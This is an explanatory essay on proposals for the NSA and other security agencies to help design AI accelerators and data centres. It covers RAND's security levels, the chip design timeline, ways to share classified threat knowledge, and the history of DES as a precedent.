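# Government security-agency involvement in the design of AI chips and data centres

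## The proposal to bring security agencies into AI hardware design

Some specialists propose that intelligence and security agencies, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA), should help companies design the chips and data centres that run advanced AI. They argue that a purely commercial design cannot withstand the strongest foreign intelligence services, because its engineers do not know what those services can do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes the case most bluntly. Other specialists have made milder suggestions before and since. The proposals differ mostly in how involved an agency should be, from publishing advice to owning the data centre building.

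### The hardware and the companies behind it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google designs its own, the TPU. An AI data centre is a building that houses many accelerators and their power supply, cooling and networks. Leading models run on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

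No one company makes all of this. A chip designer such as Nvidia draws the circuits but has no factory of its own for them. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, etches the circuits into silicon and then packages the result, which means joining the processor to its memory and power connections. The memory comes from other firms, SK Hynix of South Korea among them. Server makers mount the packaged chips on boards, construction companies put up the building, and a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon usually runs it. The AI laboratory that trains the models, OpenAI or Anthropic for instance, is often a tenant. (Google is designer, cloud company and laboratory at once, though it too depends on outside foundries.)

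An agency helping with AI hardware design would therefore have several designs to work on, and some of the sensitive ones belong to obscure suppliers. Harris and Harris single out the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server's main board that monitors temperature and power, keeps working even when the server is off, and gives whoever controls it privileged access to the server. By their account, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's supply.

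### What an attacker wants

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of the subject most later writers build on, explained the financial motive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief would pay only the running cost. The size of the weights helps the defender, however. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and IAPS adds that moving so much data out of a building unnoticed is harder than leaking an idea.

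In November 2024, Harris and Harris inspected a data centre with a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. They valued such a facility at $2 billion. One operator estimated that sabotaging a key component would cost under $20,000, but Harris and Harris redacted the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, and perhaps a year.

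An attacker may also prefer to leave the hardware running and secretly change it. A backdoor is a deliberately hidden way to gain access to a system or weaken its protection. An attacker can plant one through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with a component before it reaches the buyer. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign power that plants backdoors in peacetime for use in a war.

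### The agencies and their two jobs

Security agencies gather intelligence or protect state secrets. The NSA does both, intercepting foreign communications and protecting the systems on which American national security depends. Britain's GCHQ also does both, while the CIA mainly gathers intelligence, using human sources. Doing both jobs makes an agency attractive as an adviser, because staff who break into foreign systems know which defences have stopped them. It is also a reason for wariness, because those staff may want to keep open a flaw that their colleagues who protect systems want closed.

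The NSA has recently reorganised itself with AI in mind. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan for five "mission centers" to start in October 2026. The office that works with industry on AI security began as the AI Security Center and had become the Super Intelligence Security Center by October 2026.

### RAND's five security levels

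Most participants in this debate measure protection on a scale that RAND developed after interviewing 32 experts, including six information-security specialists from government. Each level describes a system that can probably thwart a certain class of attacker. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the attacker definitions in full, and the table condenses them.

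| Security level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
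| SL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The attacker at level 5 also has infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications networks. The budget at level 5 is a hundred times that at level 4. The leading states can each run more than a hundred level 4 operations a year, whereas level 5 covers only the few operations that matter most to the most capable states.

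RAND describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of the top class. The claim rests on expert judgement, since nobody has built such a system and seen it withstand attack. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper two. Some thought the measures for SL3 would already stop everyone, in which case AI companies hardly need the NSA. Others held that no system could seriously hinder a level 5 attacker, so even the NSA's help would achieve little against the most capable states. RAND took a position in between, judging that SL5 was "currently not possible" in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

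RAND's scale also covers only the theft of model weights. Harris and Harris criticise this because a data centre could score well and still be cheap to wreck.

### Gladstone AI's version of the proposal

Gladstone AI advises the US government on the security risks of AI. For the April 2025 report, its founders spent a year interviewing more than 100 people: special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, researchers and executives at AI laboratories, data-centre builders, and lawyers. The report's broader subject is a possible government-backed project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every task, and how to keep China from stealing or crippling it. Two of the report's recommendations concern the design stage of new data centres for leading models.

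The first is about physical attack. Harris and Harris say builders should bring in people who have carried out "denial operations", meaning operations to destroy or disable a target, and have them attack the plans on paper and the building during construction. They want companies to coordinate this work with the government, but the experts they have in mind include former operators, whom a company could presumably hire.

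The second recommendation concerns side channels, which are unintended physical signals, such as power use or radio emissions, from which an attacker can infer secrets. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of such emissions and for its partly classified standards for protecting against them. Harris and Harris argue that data-centre projects should work with intelligence and national security agencies, AI researchers, and hardware specialists from companies such as Nvidia to find and close these leaks, from the design stage through construction. They maintain that only the agencies, supported by private experts, can estimate how large the threat is.

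The report then extends the argument to chips, saying that the agencies must take part "from the very beginning" in designing the infrastructure, including accelerators. It quotes a former military security specialist who would not consider accelerators "nation-state proof" "unless the NSA or CIA is involved in designing them". People remember this quotation, but it is thin evidence because the speaker is anonymous and gives no reasons. Even the phrase "nation-state proof" is in square brackets in the original, which marks it as the report's wording rather than the specialist's. A few pages later, the report suggests a more modest arrangement in which chip companies such as Nvidia would keep control of design and do the security work themselves, with public funding, while the agencies help choose the features that current threats make most urgent.

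Asterisks replace many passages in the report, some of them a paragraph long, and tend to appear where an explanation of how an attack works would begin. A firm that advises the government on these dangers may also be inclined to think government should have a large role in addressing them, though it may have good reasons for that view.

Before Gladstone AI made its proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggested that companies may need "advice and support" from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially at the top end of SL4 and SL5. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) cites anonymous polls at AI security workshops in which most participants expected companies to need government help to reach SL5. Engineers from AI laboratories, government and data-centre firms are now drafting a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard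 for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), and marking where they think companies' own resources may not be enough.

The apparent consensus comes from a small circle. Nevo was first author of the 2024 RAND study and a co-author of its successor, whose first author also co-wrote the IAPS report. Belfield, Dean, the standard's drafters and Gladstone AI all started from RAND's security levels. They all believe that the highest level requires some kind of government help, but outside the Gladstone report, hardly any of them make the much more specific claim that the NSA should take part in chip design.

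### Four degrees of involvement

"Involved in designing" can mean several things, and arguments for one of them often slide into arguments for another. It helps to separate four.

A security agency can publish voluntary guidance that anyone can read. In October 2026 the NSA's AI security centre joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, and others in advising organisations on how to prepare for incidents involving superintelligence (NSA, 2026). IAPS wants NIST to lead the writing of a security standard specifically for AI data centres, with the NSA among the contributors. Public guidance costs little and is open to inspection, but attackers can read it too, so an agency will leave out its most valuable secrets.

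An agency can review a design after the company has finished it. Nevo proposes something similar for AI systems already in use. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack the strategically important ones, using software flaws unknown to the makers, physical break-ins and deception. Companies would then have to fix the weaknesses these attacks exposed. Fixing software may take days, but fixing a chip may have to wait for its next version.

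Advice during design comes earlier, while engineers still have choices to make. Agency staff tell the company which choices a foreign service would exploit, and the company decides. Both of Gladstone AI's design-stage recommendations call for this kind of advice, as does Belfield's suggestion.

Finally, the government can direct the design or own the result. Nevo, for example, describes full-scale SL5 data centres that the government would own and private partners would help run, on the model of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead construction and the intelligence agencies would contribute counterintelligence, so the NSA would not be in charge even under this most ambitious plan.

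### The premises of the argument

Behind the case for agency help at the design stage stand five premises:

1. Foreign states will attack AI hardware with their best methods.
2. Security agencies know of methods that companies do not.
3. Designers cannot add the necessary protection later.
4. Companies will not provide it on their own.
5. An agency's involvement does more good than harm.

The claim that states will attack is the easiest of these to accept. In a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the "models, research, and people" of AI laboratories. The agency was answering reports that it was slowing AI down, and the statement does not mention chips or buildings, but it is consistent with past attacks. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have entered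 critical American networks and stayed there undetected for months or even years. It is harder to accept that an AI data centre would be among the few targets that states consider worth a level 5 operation. Harris and Harris assume it would be, because they expect superintelligence to be a weapon. Someone who expects less of AI could accept that states will attack and still think SL4 is enough.

The claim that agencies know more has decent support. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-class state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans from published cases will underestimate its opponent. But the claim is hardest to check for side channels, where it matters most for hardware, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about them. Harris and Harris consider it plausible that some states can extract a model's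 weights directly through side channels, but they redact their reasons, so readers can't assess them. The only evidence they disclose is a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. An architecture is the model's layout before training, and it contains far less information than the weights. The demonstration shows that power consumption can leak information about a model, but not whether it can leak the terabytes needed to copy the weights.

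Harris and Harris say security "can't be bolted on later". IAPS makes the more careful claim that building protection in from the outset is simpler, cheaper and "sometimes necessary". That claim is easier to defend, and parts of the Gladstone report lend it some support. The operators who found the $20,000 attack thought that simple, cheap additions would block its least expensive forms, and the report elsewhere urges the development of security devices that owners could fit to existing chips. Whether protection must be built in from the start therefore has to be argued feature by feature. Where it can be added later, the agency might only need to review the finished product, rather than take part in the design from the start.

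The premise about companies combines two claims, that they lack the will to secure their systems and that they lack the ability. A former state hacker whom Harris and Harris interviewed alludes to both, saying that AI companies have money, "but not for this", and clever people, "but not on this topic". Nevo argues that companies lack the will, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state compromises its systems, and in a close race any firm that spends heavily on security when others do not falls behind. These are good reasons to expect too little investment, but the natural remedies are subsidies, binding standards and purchasing rules, none of which requires intelligence officers to examine circuit designs. The case for involving them in design depends on the claim that companies lack the ability, and therefore on what the agencies know.

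Supporters of the proposal give the last premise the least attention. Agency involvement could slow a design down, deter foreign buyers, or give agencies that intercept communications a chance to leave themselves a backdoor. Harris and Harris do concede some loss of speed, and write that losing the race to China through excessive security would be as bad as losing it through theft. An agency's presence also does not guarantee security. IAPS observes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, and RAND's list of well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches begins with American intelligence agencies. An agency that held the detailed plans of every leading accelerator would become another target for anyone trying to steal them.

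## When chip and data-centre designs become fixed

The case for involving agencies from the start depends on designers being unable to add the necessary protection later. Whether they can add it later depends on the protection and on when engineers can no longer change the part it belongs to. The parts of a chip become fixed in a known order over about three years. The order is looser for a data centre, because the builder has to buy some of the equipment before the drawings are complete.

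### From requirements to working chips

According to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), taking a new leading-edge chip to tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, costs more than $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. The paper presents an AI agent for shortening this process, so its estimates may be high. But Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* also gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time for a custom chip. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes the work step by step. It is not about security, but it makes fairly clear what each step settles.

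The company first sets requirements for the chip's purpose, speed, power use, size and cost. Security competes with all of these, since a circuit that encrypts data takes up silicon that could have been used for arithmetic. If nobody names a threat at this stage, designers set aside no space, power or money to defend against it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial makers, for example, leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against.

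Engineers design the architecture next. They divide the chip into blocks, give each an area, and decide how data will move between them. At this stage they also decide whether the chip will have a root of trust, a small protected part that holds its secret keys and verifies what the rest of the chip runs, and whether the server's main processor can read the accelerator's memory. If a block needs more space later, they have to take it from neighbouring blocks.

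Engineers then write the circuit description, code that specifies what every part of the chip does on each tick of its clock. In most large chips, only 20 to 30% of this code is the company's own new work. The rest comes from older designs or outside suppliers, so the choice of supplier is also a security decision. Checking the description can take up to 70% of the project's effort. Some checks are mathematical proofs, for instance that only privileged software can reach a certain part of the chip. The company then freezes the code, after which engineers may only fix bugs, through a formal procedure that includes rechecking. Even a small change can require a lot of rechecking. Wang (2026) notes in *Between Spark and Silicon* that altering one line can disturb the layout and timing of a large area if the signal feeds many other circuits.

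Design software turns the frozen code into a physical layout of gates and wires. The wire routes affect what information leaks through the chip's power use and radio emissions, so this is probably the last stage at which designers can cheaply address many side channels. Designers also scatter spare gates across the layout so they can repair a fault later without moving everything else.

After tapeout, the factory makes masks, the stencils through which it prints the circuits. A set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of accelerator, estimates that a set for the newest processes takes two to three months to prepare. Fabrication takes another three or four. Wong and colleagues also give a shorter figure of 8 to 12 weeks from tapeout to the first chips, and companies can pay to jump the queue. An agency working with the chip designer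 would see little of this stage, since foundries keep the details of their manufacturing processes secret even from their largest customers.

The first chips made from a design are for testing and rarely go on sale. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, respondents reported first-attempt success for 14% of chip projects and delays for 75%. Companies therefore plan for corrected versions. A minor correction changes little beyond some of the metal wiring. A major one requires the company to repeat the description, checking and layout, and usually needs a full set of new masks. If testers find a small security flaw in the first chips, the company can fix it along with corrections it had to make anyway, but it cannot add a missing root of trust that way.

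In volume production the factory can write a unique identity key into each chip, so the company must have decided by then who may ever know those keys. Reaching this stage takes longer than the factory times alone. Nvidia announced in 2025 that its Rubin chips were "in fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported the first quarter of large sales, worth $20 billion, in November 2026. The time from tapeout to volume sales was therefore about a year, possibly more.

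OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, fits the same pattern. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), industry analysts who inspected it, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tapeout, which puts tapeout in late 2025. OpenAI (2026) planned to deploy the chip by the end of 2026. The company advertises a design time of nine months, but it counts from "initial design". The other seven months probably include the period when the team was deciding what the chip had to do, which is when it would have needed to receive any security requirement.

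### The same requirement at three dates

Suppose a company sells a new accelerator every January, in keeping with the "annual cadence" that NVIDIA (2026) advertises. Design takes two years, engineers settle the architecture in the first six months, and volume sales begin a year after tapeout. Design of the 2030 chip therefore starts in January 2027, and the chip tapes out in January 2029. Work on a new chip starts every year, so the company always has three in progress.

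Some protections that an agency might ask for, such as encryption on the links between chips, need their own circuits. Adding one after the architecture has settled would take six months of rework, though that figure is a guess. A design with a year left before tapeout might still ship on time, but one that is nearly finished will ship late.

| Request arrives | First chip to carry the protection | Volume sales | Delay compared with an early request |
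|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027, during architecture | 2030 chip | January 2030 | None |
| December 2028, a month before tapeout | 2030 chip, held back for rework | July 2030 | 6 months |
| | or 2031 chip, reworked midway | January 2031 | 1 year |
| | or 2032 chip, from its architecture stage | January 2032 | 2 years |
| February 2030, after shipment | 2032 chip, reworked midway | January 2032 | 2 years |
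| | or 2033 chip, from its architecture stage | January 2033 | 3 years |

Delaying the 2030 chip would protect buyers soonest, but it is also the option the company will resist most. Wong and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay would cost billions of dollars. Sales in Rubin's first big quarter give a rough idea of the amount at stake, although older chips would keep selling during the delay. Releasing a corrected version after the 2030 chip has shipped makes little sense. With six months of rework and a year to reach volume production, it would arrive in August 2031, seven months after its successor went on sale.

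Even if the request is made in March 2027, a protected chip will not go on sale for almost three years. A late request means that more generations are sold without protection, and their owners will keep them for years. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) gives three years as the minimum service life for an accelerator to justify its cost. Someone advising in 2027 on the 2030 chip therefore has to anticipate attacks until at least 2033. This is a reason to consult people who know unpublished attack methods, though some of their advice is likely to go out of date.

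Nvidia plans to release Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026). That schedule may change, as Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026) mentions rumours that a new rack design will be delayed from 2027 to 2028. If the example's durations are about right, Feynman's architecture is already settled, and an agency that began work with Nvidia in December 2026 would first shape a chip sold in late 2029 or 2030. Thiergart and colleagues' draft, published in March 2026, aims for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. That left chip makers very little spare time, and the draft lists whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time as an open question.

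A shorter chip cycle would weaken the argument that an agency must be involved from the beginning, because a company would lose less by missing one cycle. If design took OpenAI's nine months instead of two years, the wait from request to volume sales would fall to under two years. AI is already speeding up parts of the work, and the agent in *Design Conductor 2.0* designed an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours. Wang cautions that writing circuit code faster does not shorten checking and fabrication to the same degree. Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, finds that companies could probably speed up the stage after tapeout by spending more than is currently profitable.

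### From site to running data centre

Fewer public figures are available for data-centre buildings than for chips, and most of the useful ones come from the interviews by Harris and Harris. Construction alone can take well over a year.

The choice of site determines how close outsiders can get to the machines and limits how much power the machines can draw. The power limit matters because Thiergart and colleagues confine each "weight enclave", the isolated network that holds a model's weights, to one facility. A company that trains a model across several sites could not satisfy that rule by rearranging its network afterwards. It would need one site with enough power for the whole job, or a training method that tolerates carrying data between sites on encrypted disks.

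The layout then fixes which rooms hold protected machines, where people enter, and how close ventilation ducts run to sensitive equipment. These are much harder to change once the walls are up. Thiergart and colleagues want each protected zone to be a closed shell, with no gaps around pipes and ducts, and want builders to include shielding against radio emissions in the construction plans as far as practicable. Fitting such a shell around a hall full of running servers would probably require emptying much of the hall first.

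Builders may have to order power and cooling equipment before the layout is final, because many critical parts are on back-order for several years. According to Harris and Harris, a new gas plant of several hundred megawatts takes five to seven years to build, or just over two without permit and supply delays. These early orders determine who makes the parts. A buyer who discovers a year later that a transformer contains components from a hostile country may have to go to the back of the queue for a replacement. The orders also determine how many spares the site will have, and therefore how long an act of sabotage could stop it.

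Servers and accelerators arrive late in a data centre's construction, and the owner can replace them without replacing the building. The owner can therefore apply a new rule about them at the next purchase. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer can test a sample, for instance to confirm that the accelerators reject firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) that the maker has not signed. After that, the company still has to decide matters such as who may enter, what code may run and how much data may leave, and it can revise those decisions at any time.

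### The dispute over adding security later

Thiergart and colleagues say that chip makers must design hardware security features into the silicon before tapeout. They therefore advise customers to approach chip makers at the architecture stage, because "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively". The timeline supports this for any feature that needs new circuits. Their advice is for AI companies, which they say should write the features into purchase contracts, so customers as well as agencies can set requirements early.

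An AI security expert told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment". The same expert thought that SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centres, and several specialists in physical and personnel security agreed. People quote these estimates together, but they support different conclusions. The SL4 estimate shows that the work is slow, which is a reason to start soon. It is little evidence of whether existing buildings would be adequate, because hiring, vetting and purchasing alone could take two years.

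The SL5 estimate bears on retrofitting, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. It rests on anonymous expert judgement, and Harris and Harris are inconsistent about how certain they are. They write in one place that data centres "probably" can't be retrofitted, and in another that retrofitting cannot bring existing facilities up to the appropriate TEMPEST standards. They also recommend that the government fund experimental retrofits alongside new buildings, though they expect some or all of these projects to fall short. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Some existing halls might qualify if a rack is enough, but the interviewees are right if it takes a building.

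Shielded racks, metal cabinets that block radio emissions from the servers inside, are the clearest example of protection that an owner can buy separately. Thiergart and colleagues require them for machines that process protected models, as a second layer inside a building that must itself be shielded. They have not decided how strong the cabinets' shielding must be.

Limits on outgoing data are even easier to add, because they require no new chips or walls. The owner fits a device at the edge of the enclave that physically cannot send data out faster than a set rate. At one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about three months to leave, and the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes. The method works even if nobody notices the theft, provided the legitimate output is much smaller than the weights.

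Firmware can be updated after a chip is sold, but only within the limits of the hardware. It runs many of a chip's other protections, including the rules on who may read its memory, so an update can fix many flaws. An update cannot add a sealed store for keys if the designers did not include one. A chip can block an attacker's firmware by accepting only versions with the maker's signature, which it checks with a key put into the hardware at the factory. Designers therefore have to provide for safe updates before the chip is made.

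Software can sometimes replace a missing hardware feature. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an attacker who controls the server could combine permitted operations in a sequence that leaks the weights. Chip firmware could enforce the approved order. Alternatively, the AI company could run only pre-checked programs that each bundle many operations. This needs no cooperation from the chip maker but complicates the company's own engineering.

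Harris and Harris also suggest testing security on a small setup before building at full scale. A company can set up one GPU, or a group of eight with a simulated network, have attackers try to compromise it, and fix the weaknesses they find. Such a test can quickly expose weaknesses in racks, settings and software. If it exposes one in the accelerator's circuits, the fix has to wait for a later chip.

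### What needs early advice

Only a few protections need advice before the design is complete. On the chip, these are the ones that need their own circuits: the root of trust, memory access control, encryption between chips, and tamper sensors. In the building, they are the site, the closed and shielded shell, and the origin of parts with long delivery times. A reviewer who arrives later can mostly ask for changes to these only in the next chip or building. Access rules, data limits, approved software and most firmware repairs can wait, and so can shielded racks if the layout leaves room for them and their cooling.

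On the example's schedule, an agency would be most useful during the first six months of work on each new chip and again when test chips come back from the factory. For a data centre, it would be most useful before the company buys the site and places the large equipment orders. Agencies would therefore not have to work alongside designers throughout, but with a new accelerator every year, the chip work would recur every year.

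## How classified knowledge of threats can reach a designer

An agency that joins a chip project in its first six months can help only if it tells the designers something they don't know, and the most valuable information it has for them is secret. It can share a secret with a few cleared people, or withhold it and pass on only what it means for the design. The choice affects how much of the secret is revealed and whether anyone outside can check the advice. The best-known precedent is the NSA's secret advice to IBM on the design of a cipher in the 1970s. The public did not learn until the 1990s why parts of the cipher were designed as they were.

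### What the agencies know

A designer would benefit most from knowing an adversary's methods, such as which flaws a foreign service exploits, what equipment it uses and how close to the machine it has to get. Knowing the service's targets helps a company decide where to spend. For instance, if a service has been collecting drawings of data-centre power supplies, the builder has reason to protect the power supply before the front gate. An agency may also know that a foreign service controls a particular supplier, which a company is unlikely to discover by inspecting the parts.

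Agencies also know their own attack techniques. The NSA has a hacking unit, and in the summer of 2026 it restored the unit's old name, Tailored Access Operations (Matishak, 2026, *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*).

The reasons for secrecy are mostly practical. A warning about a supplier can reveal how the agency found out, and if the source is a person, that person may be imprisoned or killed. A foreign service that learns its method has been discovered will switch to another. The agency's own techniques work only while foreign targets have no defence against them, and a defence built into a chip sold worldwide would protect those targets too. The NSA therefore has the least reason to share the knowledge that would be most useful for testing a new chip.

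### Five routes into a design

Suppose the NSA has discovered that a foreign service can read the keys in an accelerator's root of trust by measuring small voltage changes on one of the board's power lines. The agency could get this knowledge into the next chip's design in several ways.

A security agency could brief a few cleared engineers at the chip company. They would learn the attack method itself, so they could look for the cheapest remedy and check whether other parts of the chip have the same weakness. But any of them could leak the method, and they would still know it after changing jobs. They also couldn't tell their colleagues why an extra filter is there, so someone who needs the space might later remove it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, recommends this approach for AI developers. It uses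 the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative as a model, which gives operators of critical infrastructure classified threat briefings.

Alternatively, the agency could issue a requirement without giving the reason, for example that the voltage on that line must stay within a certain range whenever the chip uses its keys. Nobody needs a clearance to meet the requirement, so the agency can send it to every engineer and supplier, including foreign ones. An odd and precise requirement does hint at the attack it is meant to prevent, though the agency could hide it among a dozen harmless ones. But engineers who don't know the purpose may meet the requirement without preventing the attack, for example by steadying that line and letting the signal leak through the next one. They also can't tell good advice from bad. Many cryptographers believe that the NSA got a backdoor into a public standard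 this way, in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

A standard with classified parameters applies the same idea to a whole industry. Under TEMPEST, roughly, cleared manufacturers learn the secret emission limit they must meet but need not learn who can listen from what distance. A foreign service that obtains a certified machine can measure its emissions and estimate the limit. Standards also become outdated, and outsiders who don't know the limit can't tell whether attackers' receivers can now pick up emissions below it.

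The agency could also stay out of the design and attack a prototype. It then needs to tell the company only that the chip failed, and roughly where. Even that narrows down the method, so the agency may hold back its best techniques. A pass therefore shows only that the chip withstood the techniques the agency used. The agency also learns a lot about the chip, and could keep a flaw for its own use instead of reporting it. This testing also comes late, because test chips exist only after tapeout.

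Finally, the agency could design the sensitive part itself and hand it over as a finished block. The chip company would learn how to connect it and little else. But anyone who buys the chip can cut it open, so the block has to stay secure even after an adversary understands it. A flaw in the block would affect every company that used it. Customers might also reasonably wonder what else it does, because the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s, had a built-in way for the government to listen in.

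A company could combine these routes by having a few cleared architects learn the classified reasons and write requirements for everyone else that don't reveal them. This may be the only workable arrangement for an American chip designer, because many of its suppliers are foreign. The quality of the protection would then depend on how well those architects turned what they learned into requirements.

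### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM submitted its cipher to the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, which adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Coppersmith, who helped design the cipher, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the NSA gave IBM "technical advice" along the way. His paper disclosed the criteria that the team had kept secret for two decades.

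DES encrypts text in blocks of 64 bits under a 56-bit key, repeating one operation for 16 rounds. Each round uses eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The cipher's security depends on these tables, because an attacker could undo the rest with simple algebra.

The secret concerned an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which follows pairs of messages through the rounds. DES mixes the key into a message with an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. An attacker doesn't know the key *k*, but if he encrypts two messages *a* and *b*, the key drops out of the difference between them:

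(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters an S-box. If that difference tends to produce a particular output difference, he can guess what enters the next round, and so on through the remaining rounds. When a pair of messages comes out with the difference he predicted, he can work out some bits of the key.

IBM's team knew this attack by 1974 and called it the T attack. They chose S-boxes in which at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs with a given input difference share the same output difference, so each table on the attacker's path cuts his chances to a quarter or less. His best remaining path ran through three neighbouring tables in every second round. The team wrote a rule against that path alone, and arranged the tables to make its chance of success as small as possible:

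7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192 ≈ 0.0043

Shortcuts at the beginning and end leave the attacker 12 of the 16 rounds to follow the path through, which means getting through the three tables six times. His chance of doing so is (35/8192)⁶, or about 6 in 10¹⁵, so he needs around 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the academic cryptographers who rediscovered the attack and published it from about 1990, arrived at the same number. The messages amount to more than a million gigabytes of text, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the victim's own machine. Coppersmith considered this infeasible.

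The design was excellent against this one attack. Schneier writes in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that with fewer than 16 rounds, a form of the attack would have taken less work than trying every key.

### What the secret design left weak

According to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*, the NSA cut the length of the DES key by more than half. But according to the agency's internal history, since declassified, the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled with IBM on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 56-bit key has 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. A large government could presumably have afforded such a search much earlier.

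The design also gave incomplete protection against linear cryptanalysis, an attack that the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. The attack looks for simple approximate relations between the bits that enter a cipher and those that leave it. IBM had made sure that no single output bit of an S-box came close to such a relation, but as far as Coppersmith remembered, nobody had checked combinations of output bits. The gap did little practical harm because, in his view, trying every key was still much easier than using linear cryptanalysis. It is unclear from his account whether the NSA didn't know of the attack in the 1970s or knew and chose not to mention it.

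It is also uncertain how much of DES's strength came from the NSA. Schneier wrote that the agency "tweaked the algorithm", whereas Coppersmith describes the S-box criteria as his own team's work. In 1978 the Senate intelligence committee concluded, in an unclassified summary of its inquiry, that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but that IBM had designed the algorithm and the agency had not tampered with it. Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001) says that IBM's researchers discovered the attack themselves and that the NSA then asked them to keep quiet. If so, DES is weak evidence that companies need an agency's secrets. The NSA would have helped by recognising the value of something IBM already knew, a much smaller contribution than the usual account suggests.

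The government published the complete algorithm but not the reasons for the design of its S-boxes, because after talks with the NSA the designers feared that the criteria would reveal the attack. Many people suspected a trapdoor. In 1976 a Stanford group that included the cryptographer Martin Hellman reported some structures in the cipher that strengthened it and others that seemed to weaken it. The group could tell that someone had chosen the S-boxes carefully, but without knowing the attack, they could not tell whether the purpose was to protect the cipher or to hide a weakness in it.

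Coppersmith's team kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis for 18 years, according to Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. During that time, the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL without knowing of the attack, and researchers broke versions of it with differential methods from 1988 onwards. Coppersmith wrote that the technique works against many ciphers, so his team was withholding a warning that other designers needed.

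He gives an insider's account and admits to strong opinions about DES, but readers don't have to take his word for the S-boxes. The tables were public, so once the criteria were published, anyone could check the tables against them. The circuits of a commercial accelerator are a trade secret, and an outsider would have to take the chip apart to check them.

### The Enduring Security Framework

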